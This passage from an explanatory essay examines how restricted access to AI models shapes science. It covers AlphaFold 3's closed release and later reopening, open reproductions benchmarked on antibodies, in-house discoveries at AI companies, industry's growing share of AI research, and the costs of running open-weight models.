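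Companies also exclude whole countries. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking developers in places it does not support, including China, from connecting their programs to its models. It initially limited GPT-Rosalind to the United States. A bigger grant would not get a scientist in an excluded country access, and the rule applies however harmless her project is.

The order to suspend Fable 5 shows that scientists abroad also depend on a company's home government. A chemist in Nairobi lost access to the model because of a decision in Washington, and had no vote or representative there.

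### How AlphaFold 3 was closed and partly reopened

Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, while AlphaFold 2 predicts only protein structures. *Science* had already published a similar model, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, in March, according to Quanta Magazine.

DeepMind did not release the code for AlphaFold 3. Scientists could use the model only on a website, for non-commercial work, and for ten predictions a day. The site also would not accept newly designed drug-like molecules, although predicting how these bind was one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a protest letter to *Nature* by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, objected that nobody outside the company could properly test such claims. Roland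 Dunbrack, who signed the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but the letter estimated that turning it into a working program would take months.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision. She told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers factors such as biosecurity. DeepMind said at first that a website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs.

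The protest quickly led members of the AlphaFold 3 team to promise to release the model for academic use within six months. More than 500 people had signed the letter by then. The number of signatures eventually passed 1,000, according to GEN.

DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024, for non-commercial use only. The code can't make useful predictions without the trained parameters, which academics could request by filling in a form. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues to expect approval in two to three days. Pazienza's study, which records 20,983 runs of AlphaFold 3, gives an idea of how much this changed. At ten runs a day, they would have taken more than five and a half years.

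Companies still cannot use AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, and nobody may train another model on its predictions. The licence also makes it harder to compare AlphaFold 3 with other models. *IntFold* (2025), which presents a competing model, reports new runs of other models where they were needed but takes AlphaFold 3's scores from an earlier benchmark because of the licence.

### The open reproductions in 2026

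Researchers at MIT published Boltz-1 nine days after DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3. The MIT Jameel Clinic called Boltz-1 the first truly open-source model to reach AlphaFold 3's accuracy. Boltz-2 followed in June 2025 and could also predict how strongly a small molecule binds, which AlphaFold 3 does not do directly. That October, a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University launched OpenFold3, a close reconstruction of AlphaFold 3.

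Claims that reproductions matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy were often too generous. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Wankowicz said that earlier reproductions had come close but were "not super precise". Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold executive committee, explained that some of the original team's small technical choices do not appear in its paper or code. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, found that AlphaFold 3 still outperformed Boltz-2 on antibodies, which many modern drugs are based on.

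By 2026, newer open models had overtaken AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies bind their targets. Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, tested five models on 200 experimentally solved complexes of an antibody and its target. All five had learned from structures released before October 2021, so none had trained on these complexes. They generated 50 predictions per complex, took the one the model was most confident in, and checked whether it was at least roughly right about how the two molecules fit together.

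| Model | Acceptable predictions | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 64.0% | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed |
| Protenix-v2 | 60.5% | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed |
| ESMFold2 | 54.0% | MIT, commercial use allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 | 53.5% | Non-commercial |
| ESMFold2-fast | 50.0% | MIT, commercial use allowed |

OpenDDE's lead over AlphaFold 3 is unlikely to be due to chance (*P* = 0.006). Protenix-v2's lead is less certain (*P* = 0.049). Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports another test, in which Protenix-v2 scored slightly lower than AlphaFold 3 (58.2% compared with 60.9%). Tamarind sells access to such models, but it also says that many earlier claims to have beaten AlphaFold 3 had failed under independent scrutiny.

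OpenDDE was the most accurate of the five models but also the slowest, and its confidence often stayed high when Ramon and colleagues paired an antibody with the wrong target or altered the surface where the two meet. It might suit a scientist who already knows that an antibody binds and wants to see how. Protenix-v2 was better at rejecting false pairs, so it might be more useful for finding an antibody that binds at all.

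The case for open models is weaker for small molecules. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) concludes that AlphaFold 3 still predicts structures better than the Boltz models, although Boltz-2's estimates of binding strength make it more useful for some work. *SeedFold* (2025) reports that one version of its model came first at placing small molecules, with a success rate of 66.48%, but the developers made this comparison themselves and used published scores for AlphaFold 3.

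### How long the restriction lasted

The restriction on AlphaFold 3 lasted about six months for academics, who could then use the model. Drug companies that only needed a similar model also waited about six months, until Boltz-1 was released. But companies that needed the same accuracy on antibodies waited more than two years before independent tests confirmed that an open model had matched AlphaFold 3 on them.

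In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it says predicts more accurately than AlphaFold 3. The company has no plans to reveal how the system works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called it an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" but added that outsiders know nothing of the details.

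IsoDDE came 21 months after AlphaFold 3. If private models make a leap every 21 months and outsiders need six months to catch up each time, outsiders lack the best model 29% of the time. If they need 26 months, roughly as long as catching up took for antibodies, they never have it. Outsiders can therefore remain permanently behind even if the restriction on each model is temporary.

*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) appeared in July, five months after IsoDDE. Its abstract claims "IsoDDE-level" accuracy for OpenDDE, but its own comparison still shows a gap on antibodies. Outsiders cannot run IsoDDE to check either team's claim. Patsnap quotes one scientist as saying that Isomorphic doesn't describe how it separated training data from test data, so its performance is hard to judge. If test data leaked into the training data, nobody outside the company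 could detect it.

IsoDDE may also be harder to copy than AlphaFold 3, which was trained on public structures and described in a detailed paper. Only about 2% of public protein structures include a drug-like molecule, while drug companies have thousands more of these in private archives. If IsoDDE's accuracy comes from such data, a better algorithm may not be enough to match it. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data made much difference, because his own team keeps improving its results with public data. Five drug companies are using OpenFold3, an open model, as the starting point for a closed one. They are training it on their private structures without showing them to each other, and the combined model goes back to the companies.

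### Discoveries made inside the companies

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for 87 years. The conjecture concerns maps, which turn one set of numbers into another by means of polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. Alpöge's counterexample takes three numbers and returns three:

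*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). It has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two places.

Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with pen and paper. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked proof in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* within about a day of the announcement. Access to a strong model may matter a great deal for finding such a result, but hardly at all for verifying it.

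It is less clear whether an outsider could have found the Jacobian result first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* names Fable 5 as the model used. The public had access to Fable 5 for three days in June, and it had returned by August, since Anthropic was updating its biology filters then, but these dates don't show whether outsiders could use it on the day of the discovery. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, argues that people at AI companies gain a significant advantage from unreleased models, better software and more computing power. The Jacobian result is weaker evidence for this than it first seems, because Alpöge credited a model that Anthropic had already released, and he also had a doctorate in mathematics and a colleague who suggested the question.

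OpenAI has produced major results in-house too. In November it released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have since re-proved the method that achieves this speed, which OpenAI had published in October. This shows that they could check and reproduce the method, but not that they had access to the same model when OpenAI found it.

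In biology, a result that a company produces in-house can be harder for others to repeat. Anthropic had its models design proteins that bind to chosen targets, and two outside laboratories tested the designs. Anthropic is unusually open about the work, reporting its prompts and the outcome of every design it sent, including the failures. But most of the campaigns used Mythos Preview, which belongs to a line of models that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The company also used two open models, ESMFold2 and Protenix-v2, to choose among the designs.

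Insiders generally have a head start. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) writes that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. By the company's estimate, agents do 3.1 days' worth of work for each day its typical researcher works. Even if that figure is too high, a lead of a few months can decide a race with only one winner, such as the race to settle a famous conjecture.

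### Who does AI research, and on what

Companies have come to dominate AI research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the models that used the most computing power for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams drawn only from industry built 81%.

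Stanford's AI Index for 2025 also attributed nearly 90% of the previous year's notable models to industry, although this is not directly comparable with the earlier figures, which cover large models. Frazier describes colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas leaving for AI companies, but does not count the departures. He worries that too few independent experts will remain to help govern those companies.

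This shift seems to affect what academics study. Across 25 areas of machine learning, Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic teams lost the most ground where papers had begun to mention computing power more often. They also found that academics increasingly study models that companies have released. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers on Google's language model BERT and related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. By giving BERT away, Google made some questions much cheaper to study than others.

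The evidence is about AI researchers, and it is less clear that companies steer other sciences. They do have commercial reasons to favour some subjects. Isomorphic Labs has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, and drugs for a parasite that mostly infects poor people are unlikely to attract deals of that size. But Hammersley notes that Anthropic has started a programme to find drugs for neglected diseases. The programme may do a lot of good, though Anthropic still chooses the diseases and can end it.

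### Open-weight models as an alternative

A scientist who dislikes these conditions can download an open-weight model. The best open-weight language models come from Chinese companies and trail the best commercial ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. Such estimates rely on benchmark scores, so the lag could be longer for tasks that benchmarks do not cover.

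Running a model yourself can be cheap or very expensive, depending mainly on its size. The computer needs at least

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

OpenDDE has 655 million parameters, which take up about 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes each, plus working space. Pazienza ran AlphaFold 3 on a graphics card that Google rents out for less than a dollar an hour. A language model with 500 billion parameters would need 500 gigabytes even at one byte each, or at least seven of the 80-gigabyte H100 chips in Pazienza's study. Eight would cost about $88 an hour. The heavy-use laboratory described earlier starts 20 long agent runs a day, but it would have to start at least 22 an hour before renting the chips became cheaper than paying $3.98 a run for Opus 5.5.

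Most scientists would therefore do better to pay a hosting company by the token to use an open-weight language model. They would again depend on a supplier, but several companies can host the same model, so no single company can easily raise the price or retire the model for everyone. A university with confidential patient records might still prefer to buy its own machines.

Users' copies can also outlast the original download. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* describes a collection of seven open models that run in one program. The person who compiled it could not reach ByteDance's official download of Protenix-v2, so they used a copy that other users had kept and confirmed that it was identical to the original. Researchers can therefore repeat a study that used Protenix-v2 even if ByteDance never restores the download.

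A company that releases one version of a model openly can still keep the next one private. Chai Discovery, for example, released Chai-1 under a licence that allows commercial use but did not release Chai-2. Many of the best open models come from companies, including ByteDance's Protenix and Aureka's OpenDDE, so the supply depends partly on business decisions, and a company that gives a model away to attract users may stop once it has them.

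For ordinary analysis, using a model a few months behind the best usually matters little. Nobody else has the ecologist's meadow data, so she is not racing anyone to analyse it. If last spring's best model could write a correct regression that accounts for plots in the same meadow, an open model that reaches the same level this autumn can too. The delay matters more if she wants an agent to run the whole project, because even the best agents in this year's tests made serious mistakes, and each new generation may make fewer. It matters most to people who compete on speed, such as mathematicians and drug developers.

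### The companies' case

The companies can reply that these models would not exist without them. Few universities could pay for the computing, and a firm that had to give away every model might not build the next one. The companies also sell most of their models to anyone in a supported country and give some scientists free accounts. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article similarly argued that Google could have kept AlphaFold 3 secret or charged for every prediction.

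The argument about cost is strong for large language models. In 2022, industry alone built 16 of the 23 new models with more than a billion parameters, and universities alone built one. The largest such model from an academic team used less than 1% as much computation as industry's largest, even though the team had a national supercomputer.

Cost is a weaker barrier for specialised scientific models. OpenDDE's developers, for example, trained it mostly on 400 GPUs. Renting them at the list price Pazienza gives for that type of chip would cost about $48,000 a day, or $1.4 million a month. Few laboratories could afford that, but a national research agency could, and everyone could then use the result. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend spending public computing on subjects that companies have little reason to pursue, such as neglected tropical diseases and languages with few speakers.

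Paying to develop a model does not entitle a company to scientific credit for claims that nobody else can test. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but argued that a disclosure as limited as AlphaFold 3's belonged on a company website, not in a journal. Besiroglu and colleagues suggested a compromise in which approved outsiders test a model without getting a copy. That could protect a company's investment and still expose data leakage or an exaggerated score. Scientists who want to modify the model or build on it would still have to wait for an open one.
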